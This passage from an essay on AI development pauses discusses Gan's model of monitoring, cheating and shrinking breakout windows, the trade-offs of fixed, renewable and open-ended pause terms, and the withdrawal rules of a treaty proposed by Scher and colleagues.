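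The standard for deterrence is also low. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats has a 68% chance of succeeding. Reducing that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, which is more than three times the amount the countries would pay for. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm.

The shrinking window is more convincing than the dates because it follows from a simple assumption, that computing power keeps growing while capabilities stand still. If the order also stopped the growth of computing power, the window in Gan's model would stop shrinking.

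### Fixed, renewable and open-ended terms

A pause with a fixed term lets developers keep their teams together and lets investors estimate their losses. A research cluster that lasts five years would lose 10% of its useful life to a six-month pause and 40% to a two-year one, unless it served customers in the meantime. But investors who know when research will restart have good reason to keep buying chips, which adds to the computing power that builds up during the pause.

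An end date also makes some kinds of cheating less attractive. A secret project that needs eight months to overtake a rival achieves little if it starts two months before the pause ends. In Gan's main example, a follower starts out needing 12 months to catch up, so a pause of less than a year would end before the follower could overtake the leader. Secret research on better methods would still be useful at any point, because a developer could save its discoveries for its first run after the pause.

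A government could begin with a short order and renew it. Investors would plan for the total length they expected, however short the first term was. If they thought each six-month term had a 70% chance of renewal, they would expect the pause to last 6 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 20 months on average. They might cut spending before the first extension, and developers would have a reason to lobby before each deadline. But renewal could improve compliance and make agreements easier to sustain, because a company or country caught cheating would risk losing the other side's cooperation in later terms. Gan's model leaves out this effect.

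An open-ended order would probably reduce investment in research clusters the most, which would slow their build-up and preserve more breakout time. But the costs to developers would keep growing, and without an end date to wait for, they would have more reason to continue their research in secret or move it abroad.

Scher and colleagues' treaty would be open-ended, with a review conference every three years. In Gan's main example, cooperation would break down well before the first conference, though the treaty's technical body could tighten the limits at any time. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. That rule is meant to stop a country from leaving and immediately racing ahead, but a country determined to race might ignore it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty,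 noting that North Korea continued its nuclear programme after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, despite sanctions.
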